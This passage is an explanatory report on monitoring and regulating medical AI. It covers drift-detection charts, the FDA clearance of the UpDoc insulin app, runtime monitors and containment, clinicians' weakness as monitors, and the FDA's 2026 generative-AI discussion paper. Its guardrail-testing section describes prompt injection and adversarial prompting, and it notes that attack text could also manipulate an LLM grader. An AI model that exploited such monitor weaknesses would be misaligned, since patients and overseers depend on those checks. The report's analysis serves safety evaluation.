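With ten confirmed cases of pneumonia a week, a limit of 20 would produce a false alarm about twice a year, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously. A limit of 30 would produce a false alarm only once in a little under two years and detect the real decline in about six weeks. By then, the classifier would have missed about six more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. A small hospital with one case a week would need more than a year to detect the same decline. It could pool its data with other hospitals', but pooling can hide a local fault. If sensitivity falls by ten points at one of ten equally busy hospitals, the combined sensitivity falls by only one point.

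This simple chart assumes that the analyst knows the original miss rate exactly, but analysts seldom do. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, developed a version that estimates the starting performance from the data and adjusts the limit as patients arrive. It is designed to keep the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period below a chosen level. They tested it on hospital records, using a program that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for a locked model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a model that they retrained continually stayed well calibrated.

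Someone also has to choose what to monitor. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three options for a program that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Average predictive values are easy to interpret, but they can stay constant while the program fails one group of patients. Separate thresholds for each group would reveal that failure, but they require more data and create more chances of a false alarm. The strictest option tests whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. It can react fastest, but an alarm may concern only a very small group, or a fault that the program had from the start.

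### Late and missing answers

A chart can detect a failure only once the correct answers are known. For Fibresolve, the lung program, that can take months, so the program would stay in use long after it began to fail, even if the chart needed few cases to detect the failure.

A clinic may never learn whether some of a program's results were correct. Suppose a program with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. It flags 174 patients with the disease and 80 without it. If only flagged patients see a specialist, the clinic learns that 174 of the 254 referrals were correct, but not that the program missed 26 patients. The sensitivity calculated from the clinic's records would be 100%. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it affected diagnostic tests long before machine learning.

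The clinic could also send a random sample of the 746 unflagged patients to the specialist. A 10% sample would be about 75 patients and would contain two or three of the missed cases. At that rate, the clinic would have to screen many thousands of patients to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity.

A cheaper method, which needs no right answers, is to watch only the program's inputs and outputs, such as the patients' ages, the brightness of the images or the share of patients flagged. It can raise a warning on the day a new camera arrives. But a rise in the share of flagged patients could mean that the program has deteriorated or that more people are ill. The method can also miss a change in the relation between symptoms and disease if the inputs look the same as before. A warning is a good reason to collect right answers, which are still needed to tell whether the program has deteriorated.

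### When clinicians act on the prediction

A prediction can also change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Feng and colleagues (2022) give the example of TREWS, a program that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Clinicians who see an alert tend to order antibiotics sooner, which prevents shock in some patients.

Suppose a program of this kind flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock under standard care, and early treatment prevents half of those cases. The records will show 20 cases of shock among 100 alerts, so the program will appear to have been right about only 20 patients when it was right about 40. The better the treatment works, the worse the program looks. A chart based on these records could falsely suggest that the program is failing. Retraining on them could do more harm, because the new model might learn that such patients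 are at low risk.

One remedy is to monitor only the patients who received standard care, since nobody altered their outcomes. Most of those patients have low predicted risk, so the average error rate among them is a poor guide to the error rate for everyone else. Feng and colleagues show that the method can still work if the analyst compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds.

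The first condition is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This fails when a doctor notices something the records omit, such as grey skin. The second condition allows for that, as long as its effect stays constant over time. Suppose patients with a certain score have a true risk of shock of 20%, but only 15% of the untreated ones go into shock, because doctors pick out the sicker ones for treatment. If the figure for untreated patients later rises to 25% and the five-point gap has not changed, the true risk has risen to 30%. The analyst can calculate this ten-point rise without knowing the size of the gap, because it cancels out.

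That second condition is easily broken, because clinicians' trust in a program tends to change as they use it. Too much trust also slows the detection of errors. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain, so the chart has almost no data where errors matter most.

Randomisation would solve the problem more cleanly. Feng and colleagues (2023) consider assigning patients at random to a follow-up appointment or none, whatever the program predicts. That is defensible when doctors are unsure whether the appointment helps, but no hospital could withhold antibiotics at random from patients who seem to be developing sepsis.

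Another bias can make the program look better than it is. A hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the program had earlier rated that patient as high-risk. The records then show a correct prediction, even though the prediction helped cause the readmission.

### The FDA's position

FDA scientists co-wrote both monitoring papers, but no general FDA rule requires the maker of a cleared classifier to measure its accuracy in use. Special controls can require it for a particular type of device, and an authorised change plan can commit a maker to it.

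In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, marked as not for implementation, on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life cycle. The draft covers design, development, deployment and maintenance, and the documents a maker should submit before sale. According to *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025), it also discusses plans for monitoring a device after sale to detect and respond to data drift.

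The following September, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that makers test many of these devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The request asks basic questions about performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources, what should trigger a closer evaluation, and how users affect performance. The FDA stated that it was not proposing any policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

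The draft guidance was still not final in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on its second-priority list, and in April 2026 the head of the FDA's device centre said staff were still working through the comments (MedTech Dive, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Proposals to accept less evidence before sale in return for monitoring afterwards depend heavily on what the final version contains.

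## Can a verified system contain an unverified part?

Monitoring reveals a fault only after it has affected patients. Engineers can also limit in advance how much harm a faulty component can do, through an arrangement known as containment. The component that nobody can prove correct only proposes outputs, and a simpler component that engineers can check determines what takes effect.

Suppose an unverified program supplies data *u* to a verified one, which then changes a patient's insulin dose from *d* to *D*(*u*, *d*). Engineers can try to prove that no change exceeds 20%:

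|*D*(*u*, *d*) − *d*| ≤ 0.2*d* for every possible *u*

If they succeed, the limit holds however often the unverified program fails, so nobody has to measure its failure rate to rely on the limit. But the proof covers only the size of the change, and a change of 15% can still be wrong for the patient.

### UpDoc and its predicate

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281), a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician uses a web portal to set the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and the response to high or low readings. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter or continuous monitor can also send readings directly.

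The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a cloud application made up of a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. The application uses rules to compute insulin instructions from the clinician's settings and the facts collected in the conversation. A programmer can verify these rules because they have an exact specification.

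UpDoc's predicate is d-Nav, an insulin calculator from the company Hygieia that the FDA cleared in 2019. Innolitics' *d-Nav System* explains that patients type in their readings or a linked meter sends them, and fixed rules produce the next dose. The app sends changed doses to patients without the prescriber's agreement. It stops adjusting doses if a patient departs too far from its recommendations or if the daily total exceeds a threshold set by the prescriber. Hygieia had in turn claimed that d-Nav was equivalent to My Insulin Doser, which ran on PCs and Palm Pilots, so two equivalence claims connect UpDoc, an app that holds conversations, to that program.

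UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes voice and chat entry as a key difference from d-Nav, but the comparison table in the FDA's decision summary lists only one difference, the range of supported insulins.

### The evidence for clearance

The FDA entered "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies", but UpDoc did submit software and cybersecurity tests, as well as human-factors studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA held the software documentation to the requirements for a "major level of concern" because a wrong dose recommendation could harm a patient. It concluded that users could operate the app without errors that would compromise safety or treatment.

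Software documentation and tests are the right evidence for whether the code follows the dosing rules. For the Conversation Service, the obvious evidence would be an error rate with a confidence bound, like the ones the FDA requires for glucose monitors. The public documents do not include such a rate, or even the number of people in the human-factors studies.

The nearest thing to clinical evidence is an earlier Stanford trial by researchers including Sharif Vakili, now UpDoc's chief executive. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave 16 patients a rules-based voice program built on Amazon's Alexa, while another 16 received usual care. The usual-care group also had smart speakers, but these only reminded patients to fill in a log. The median time to reach a good dose was 15 days with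 the program and more than 56 days without it. Patients using the program had 11 episodes of mild low glucose, and it cut the dose after each one. The usual-care group logged 10 such episodes, and neither group had a severe one.

These are good results, but with 16 users, seeing no severe episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 17% over eight weeks. The trial also relied mainly on readings that patients reported themselves, and users of the program reported theirs by speaking to it. If the program had misheard a reading, the results would have included the wrong number as if it were correct.

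UpDoc's clearance includes a change plan that covers default settings, new insulins, extra dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, interface changes and new ways of entering data. (The FDA's summary refers to six categories but lists only these five.) Each update must pass all of its automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. The list does not include replacing the model behind the conversation, so the plan would not cover a new version of that model from an outside supplier.

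Data from a new source must match manually entered values with "zero tolerance for deviation". A programmer can meet this requirement for a meter that transfers a number. But the new sources may include voice commands, and no test can show that speech recognition software never makes a mistake. Even if it recorded 300 spoken readings correctly, its true error rate could still be 1%.

### Does UpDoc contain a language model?

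In June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for the first medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told the publication that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The same article quotes Vakili and describes UpDoc as a company that uses agentic AI.

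Outside commentators have mostly accepted the company's account. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, from the law firm McGuireWoods, links the announcement to the December clearance but attributes the claim of being first to UpDoc. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) is more cautious, despite its title. It notes that UpDoc might have been referring to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published, and that the public record for K253281 names no model. It also cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used GPT-4 and models from Google.

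These accounts would be consistent if the FDA counts UpDoc as a dose calculator and reserves the term "generative AI-enabled" for devices whose medical output comes from a generative model. They would also be consistent if the version the FDA reviewed had no language model. The 2024 reports make the first explanation more plausible, but the public documents do not confirm either one. In both cases, the clearance is poor evidence that the FDA has found a language model safe for patients, because the public record contains no evaluation of one.

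The clearance is also narrower than the announcement. UpDoc describes a platform that helps with laboratory orders and coordinates care teams, but the FDA cleared software for managing insulin in type 2 diabetes.

### One misheard reading

Suppose a patient takes 40 units of insulin a day. Under the clinician's plan, the app averages the last three morning readings and raises the dose by 10% if the average is above 130 mg/dL. The readings are 112, 118 and 115, which average 115, so the dose should stay the same. But the Conversation Service records "one eighteen" as "one eighty". The average becomes 136, and the app raises the dose to 44 units. The dosing code follows its specification, so even a complete proof of that code would not prevent the error.

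One small increase will probably not harm this patient. Repeated errors are more dangerous, and could happen if the software doesn't recognize the patient's accent well. Four successive increases of 20% would roughly double the dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). As the dose rose, the patient's glucose would fall, and the lower readings would normally correct the mistake, provided the app recognized them correctly.

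UpDoc's documents describe several features that could stop or limit such an error:

| Feature | How it could help | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer from a meter or monitor | There is no speech to mishear | The patient has no linked device, or speaks instead |
| Default limit of 20% on each change | Keeps a single error small | The error repeats, or the clinician has set a wider limit |
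| Maximum dose | Stops a series of increases | The maximum is well above what the patient needs |
| Lock when the patient reports certain symptoms | Stops an increase and sends the patient to a doctor | The app misses the symptom, or the patient has none |
| Clinician review after repeated decreases | Draws attention to a run of low readings | The error causes increases |
| Log of readings | Lets the patient or clinician spot a wrong number | Nobody compares the log with the meter |

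The app could also repeat each number and ask the patient to confirm it. Innolitics includes confirmations in its sketch of how UpDoc probably works, but the FDA's documents do not mention them.

The symptom lock is supposed to limit the harm from a bad conversation, but it gets its information from that same conversation. A patient who mentions feeling "a bit wobbly before breakfast" may be describing low glucose, but if the Conversation Service records no symptom, the lock never engages.

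Containment also does little to control what the app tells the patient. UpDoc can deliver its instructions by voice or chat. If a language model words the message, it could state the wrong dose or add advice, even after the rules have computed the right dose. A developer can prevent a wrong number by inserting the computed dose into a fixed sentence, but the public documents do not show whether UpDoc does this. A limit on dose changes also does not help a patient who needs more insulin but does not get it because the app recorded high readings as normal.

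### Run-time monitors in aviation

Aircraft engineers have used containment for decades. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, with a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the system is about to leave the range of states from which the simple controller can recover, and if so, switches to the simple controller. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the idea, because its backup flight controls used the 747's older, better understood control laws.

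In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this approach. The first version covered unmanned aircraft. The standard allows a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify to help fly the aircraft, as long as a verified monitor can hand control to a verified recovery function.

The approach depends on a known safe state, a boundary that a simple program can check, and enough time to switch. Take a drone that must not cross a fence and can always stop and hover. If it flies at speed *v*, the monitor takes time *t* to react and the brakes slow the drone at rate *a*, it needs a distance of

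*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second it needs about 128 metres, so a monitor that always switched at 60 metres would switch too late. A real design would add a margin for wind, errors in the measured position and any acceleration during the half-second reaction time.

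Insulin dosing allows plenty of time. Hygieia argued in its d-Nav submission that a patient would not use a new breakfast dose until the next breakfast, about 24 hours later. A safe state is harder to define. Keeping the dose unchanged is usually reasonable, but wrong for a patient whose glucose is falling too low. When UpDoc locks, it tells the patient to seek medical attention, so the last step of its fallback depends on a doctor being available.

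Many medical classifiers are difficult to include in a verified system, mainly because a simple program cannot check their answers. It can check that a chest X-ray is sharp and comes from an approved scanner, but not that "no pneumonia" is the right answer. Chatbot developers often use a trained guardrail as the checker, but the guardrail is also unverified.

### Clinicians as monitors

When no program can check an answer, device makers usually rely on a clinician to do it. Recent experiments give reason to doubt how well this works.

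*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI program. The researchers told them that the program was 96% accurate, then made it worse in four stages, from 90% correct to 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. In the last three stages they did worse with the program than participants had done alone. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the program had got worse.

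When every recommendation was wrong, the participants still got 58% of the answers right. But a monitor that misses two in five errors falls far short of what an aircraft engineer would accept. The experiment was also artificial, because the program failed quickly and completely, and participants had no patient to examine. A real fault might be subtler and so harder to notice, although a doctor would also have other information to compare with the program's answer.

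The obvious remedies have had disappointing results. Schlicker and colleagues required half the participants to judge each recording before seeing the recommendation. In the final stage this group scored 52%, against 65% for the others. In another study, described in *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI advice lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians completed 20 hours of AI training before they could consult ChatGPT on invented cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians.

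Working conditions can make this worse. Radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* considered human oversight essential, but the study warns that heavy workloads can make reviews superficial, especially when a program seems reliable.

UpDoc relies less on the clinician's vigilance, because the clinician mainly sets the rules and limits beforehand and does not have to approve every dose. This avoids having a tired reviewer accept a plausible recommendation, but a misheard reading can change a dose before any clinician sees it.

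### Checks that fail together

The chance that an error gets past a check is

P(both fail) = P(program fails) × P(check fails, given that the program has failed)

People often replace the last term with the check's ordinary failure rate. This is correct only if the check and the program fail independently, which they don't when the check is a clinician who sees the program's answer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The least experienced radiologists were about 80% accurate when the suggestion was correct and about 20% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy was 82% with correct suggestions and 46% with wrong ones.

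Suppose a program is wrong on 10% of mammograms and an inexperienced radiologist checks its answers. If the radiologist's errors were independent of the program's, with the usual error rate of 20%, a wrong result would get through in 2% of cases. With the 80% error rate from the experiment, a wrong result would get through in 8% of cases, so the review would remove only a fifth of the program's errors instead of four fifths. With a very experienced radiologist, a wrong result would get through in about 5.5% of cases instead of 1.8%. These numbers may not carry over to clinics, because the experiment used wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, far more than a usable product would produce.

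People and programs can also make the same mistakes without influencing each other. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors carried out 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%) where they could not see its advice and in 29 of 51 (57%) where they could.

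The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But the 40% cannot come from over-reliance, because those doctors never saw the advice. Some cases misled both the doctor and the program. The assistant was still useful overall, since the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62% to 75%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

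Automated checks can share failures in the same way. Suppose an app like UpDoc mishears 1% of glucose readings and misses 1% of the symptoms that patients report. If these errors were independent, both would occur in 1 of every 10,000 conversations in which a patient reports a symptom. But suppose 2% of conversations take place over a bad phone line. In those, the app gets each item wrong 40% of the time, while in the rest it does so only 0.2% of the time. Each overall error rate is still about 1%, but both errors now occur together in about 1 conversation in 310:

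0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032

A third check that relies on the same phone line helps much less than its own error rate suggests:

| Checks that must all fail | If failures are independent | If a bad line affects them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 310 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 |

One check that fails for a different reason can catch more errors than three checks that share the same phone line. If the app compared the spoken number with one sent directly by the meter, and this comparison missed 1% of errors for reasons unrelated to the line, a wrong reading would get through only once in 10,000 conversations.

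Testing each check separately will not reveal shared failures, because each check has the same 1% error rate in both columns of the table. The tester has to run the checks together on the same conversations and count how often they all fail. To rule out a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 conversations with no joint failures, and a realistic share of those conversations must have bad phone lines.

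## How does the FDA propose to judge generative AI devices?

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce new content such as text or images). The paper is neither guidance nor policy. It does not specify what evidence makers should submit, and it leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches it discusses. In it, the FDA asks the public 26 questions, with responses due by 19 October.

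Formal guidance could be years away, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA authorised change control plans for years before it finalised guidance on them, so makers may again learn what the agency wants mainly from its decisions on individual devices.

### Why sampling is harder

When an LLM writes the medical advice itself, there is no verified code like UpDoc's dosing rules to determine the answer, so the evidence has to be about the LLM's answers. Usually that evidence would be an error rate in a representative sample. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks testing such a sample may be impractical for these devices, because users can enter anything and the outputs vary.

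Sampling works for testing an X-ray classifier, despite the huge number of possible inputs, because its maker knows roughly what those inputs will be. The maker of a medical chatbot doesn't know before launch what people will ask, so it cannot easily draw a sample that resembles real use. The chatbot also does many different jobs. If it handles 50 kinds of question, and each kind needs about 3,000 error-free trials to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, someone has to grade 150,000 answers.

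The FDA had taken these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. In its slides for the meeting, the FDA warned that open-ended inputs make a product's intended use hard to define, and that the device maker does not control the foundation model, the general-purpose model underlying the product. The meeting did not settle whether new rules were needed. RAPS reported that the industry group AdvaMed afterwards told the FDA that the agency's existing powers were enough, while radiologists asked for new routes to market. A second meeting, in November 2025, dealt with generative AI devices for mental health.

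The discussion paper proposes assessing a device somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. Examiners test a doctor on a range of skills rather than on every case the doctor might meet. Supervisors then watch the doctor at work, and assessment continues afterwards.

This analogy is weakest in assuming that exam results predict performance outside the exam. Examiners know from long experience what a doctor who passes can be trusted to do, but an LLM might answer a hard question about drug interactions correctly and then fail when a patient words an easy one oddly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" for a similar reason. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation-model companies, wants the FDA to evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions, without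 implying that a system has general competence like a person's.

### Two measures of risk

The amount of evidence required would depend on how risky the device is. The FDA suggests rating each function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence range from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

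Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples of lower- and higher-risk software. When software only provides information, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high-risk. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection is lower-risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

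The FDA would judge the software by what it does in practice, so an instruction would still count as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor." A conversation that starts with general information can also drift into directing treatment, so the FDA would look at how whole conversations are likely to develop. It would count errors of too much caution as well as too little, because a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

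The FDA has not explained how much evidence each position on the two axes would require, or how the positions relate to classes I, II and III, as Covington points out. The Chamber supports the two axes but complains that makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and warns that if requirements rise sharply at a boundary, makers will design products to fall just below it. The warning is fair, because the difference between informing and directing can be a matter of wording. "People with these symptoms often need urgent care" and "go to hospital now" may have the same effect on a frightened patient.

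The two sides differ more sharply over patients as users. The FDA suggests that a function may count as higher-risk when its user is a patient, who usually can't check the answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment. It considers a tool that prepares questions for an appointment much safer than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The same framework can accommodate both points if reviewers ask in each case whether anyone qualified will see the output before the patient acts on it.

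### Ten elements to test

The first stage of evaluation is benchmarking, which here means running the device on many test cases outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

| Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger | Whether the device notices an emergency in time, without raising needless alarms |
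| S.2 Staying within scope | Whether users can push it into tasks it is not meant for, and whether it refuses too much |
| S.3 Uncertainty | Whether it sounds confident when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| E.3 Numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
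| E.4 Communication | Whether patients understand it, and whether it pressures them |
| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroups | Performance across dialects, accents, literacy levels and demographic groups |
| A.1 Acting as an agent | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, and asking a person before irreversible steps |

The maker would test the finished device as users will encounter it, rather than the foundation model alone, because instructions, filters and connected databases can change how the model behaves. The maker would also set its methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and have experts independent of both the maker and the model's developer grade the answers.

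Innolitics takes the paper to mean that the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would give all makers the same test. Reviewers could then compare devices, which they can't do when each maker writes its own test. But the FDA also recognises that public benchmarks have problems. Their questions may already be in a model's training data, and they can't distinguish between models once most score near the top. A shared test would regularly need new, unpublished questions, or it would become less informative with each use, as reused image sets do.

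### Element S.2

S.2 is the closest the FDA has come to describing a test for guardrails. Testers would try to get the device to leave its authorised scope. They could use adversarial prompting (wording a request to get an answer the device should refuse) or prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model will read, such as a letter the user uploads). The element also includes emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually move out of scope.

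A device that refused every request would resist all these attacks, so the FDA also counts excessive refusal as a failure. The test therefore has two measures, much like sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a chatbot about diabetes refuses 98% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly refuses 5% of proper ones. If 50 of 10,000 messages are out of scope, it will correctly refuse 49 and wrongly refuse about 500. Some of those 500 may come from patients describing symptoms that need attention, so refusing is not always safe.

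The share of attacks that succeed shows how well the device resists those attacks, but a new technique may work much better. That share is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because testers choose the inputs to cause failures. Testers also examine the whole device, so a good result does not show whether a separate guardrail stopped the attacks or the model refused by itself. If the maker later replaces the model, the guardrail may turn out to have contributed little.

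The FDA proposes no pass mark for S.2 or any other element. In a law blog article, *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the agency does not explain how makers should construct acceptance criteria. This is a serious gap, because a maker preparing for S.2 has no target figure for successful attacks or wrong refusals, whereas IDx-DR and the glucose monitors had numerical thresholds to meet.

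### From old records to a clinical trial

Benchmarks cannot fully show how a device will work with patients, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on stored data from real patients, with synthetic cases added where data are scarce
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a clinic but nobody uses its outputs for care
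- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review by clinicians of the device's performance on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA says that a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. For a program that reads images, stored data can be strong evidence, because the image would have been much the same whichever program read it. But if a conversational device asks a question that the original doctor never asked, the records contain no answer. Shadow deployment has a similar weakness, since patients can't reply to outputs they never see. Testing with actors is the first approach on the list in which the device's words reliably influence what comes next, though actors may describe symptoms more clearly than ill people do. The Chamber asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. For conversational devices, the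 FDA should probably answer that it seldom would be.

Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with a median clinician. These are very different standards. Studies of ophthalmologists cited with the IDx-DR trial suggest that a retinal program could match a typical specialist and still miss more than a quarter of cases. The FDA also asks how large the comparison studies should be.

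### Less evidence before sale, more after

The FDA's most consequential proposal is that it might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after sale. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether automated supervisory agents could do part of this monitoring.

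Innolitics, which advises device makers, proposed this exchange to the advisory committee in 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the device on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring uses real patients and continues for as long as the device is in use. The argument is strongest where the maker cannot predict what users will ask, the problem that led the FDA to write the paper.

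This approach is weaker at catching rare, serious errors. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of conversations. A premarket test of 300 conversations has a 55% chance of showing no such error, while a test of 3,000 would almost certainly show at least one. If the FDA accepts the smaller test and the chatbot then has 10,000 conversations a week, it will give dangerous advice about 20 times a week. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a week have a 33% chance of seeing a case each week, so on average they will take three weeks to find one, and by then about 60 patients will have received dangerous advice.

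This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. If they don't, even 3,000 may miss the fault, and monitoring may be the only way to find it. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error from the transcript, which they can't do if the patient left out an important symptom and the device never asked. The exchange is therefore easier to justify for a poison ivy adviser than for one that handles chest pain.

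Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the exchange even where it is reasonable, because its device centre has been reluctant to do so. The law may also limit such exchanges. Covington sees no sign that the FDA wants a separate standard for generative AI, so a maker would still have to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before sale. Monitoring can support that assurance only if the maker has committed to it in advance, with stated limits at which it will restrict or withdraw the device. Otherwise the FDA would accept weaker evidence in return for a promise to collect data.

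### An LLM as adjudicator

Grading thousands of free-text answers takes a lot of expert time. The FDA appears willing to let an LLM do some of the grading, since it says its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, which has asked the agency since 2024 to accept LLM adjudicators, suggests that experts could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and use those to prepare an LLM to grade the rest.

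The LLM's own mistakes then affect the measured error rate. Suppose the device is wrong on 1% of 10,000 questions, and the LLM flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. It flags 90 wrong answers and 198 right ones, so the device appears to be wrong 2.9% of the time. A statistician who knows how often the LLM flags right and wrong answers can correct the figure:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

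In this example, the corrected error rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is correct. But the false-flag and detection rates have to be estimated from the answers that experts graded. If experts graded 1,000 answers and about 20 were falsely flagged, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate would be roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. The corrected error rate could then be anything from zero to about 1.9%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the detection rate, which would be estimated from only about ten wrong answers.

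Experts could re-examine all 288 flagged answers, which would remove the false flags with modest effort. They would still have to check a large sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the LLM had missed. LLM adjudicators can therefore save the most work when errors are fairly common, and the least when a maker wants to show that serious errors are very rare.

Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of how well an LLM adjudicator judges a device's answers. In 2024 Innolitics proposed auditing an LLM adjudicator against acceptance rates above 95%. If a device is wrong 1% of the time, an adjudicator that approved every answer would agree with experts 99% of the time but catch no errors. Makers should report separately how many wrong answers the adjudicator catches.

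An adjudicator from a different developer can also share the device's mistakes. If both LLMs learned the same outdated guideline from the same websites, the adjudicator would approve the device's error. In tests of S.2, the adjudicator also has to read the attacks, so text that manipulates the device could manipulate the adjudicator too.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many device makers use another company's foundation model and know little about how that company built it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File. The agency would keep the file confidential, and a device maker could refer to it with the developer's permission. MedTech Dive compares the idea with the confidential files on drug ingredients that the FDA already accepts. The file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known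 failures in healthcare, results for subgroups, guardrails and commitments to announce updates.

A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The file would mainly help reviewers decide what to examine more closely. For example, if a developer reports that its model handles kidney-related doses badly, the FDA could ask a device maker for more tests of element E.3.

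The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A developer with many customers outside medicine might rather lose a few device makers than describe its training data to a regulator. Innolitics thinks the files could help developers compete for medical customers, which is plausible if enough device makers begin to choose models based on the files.

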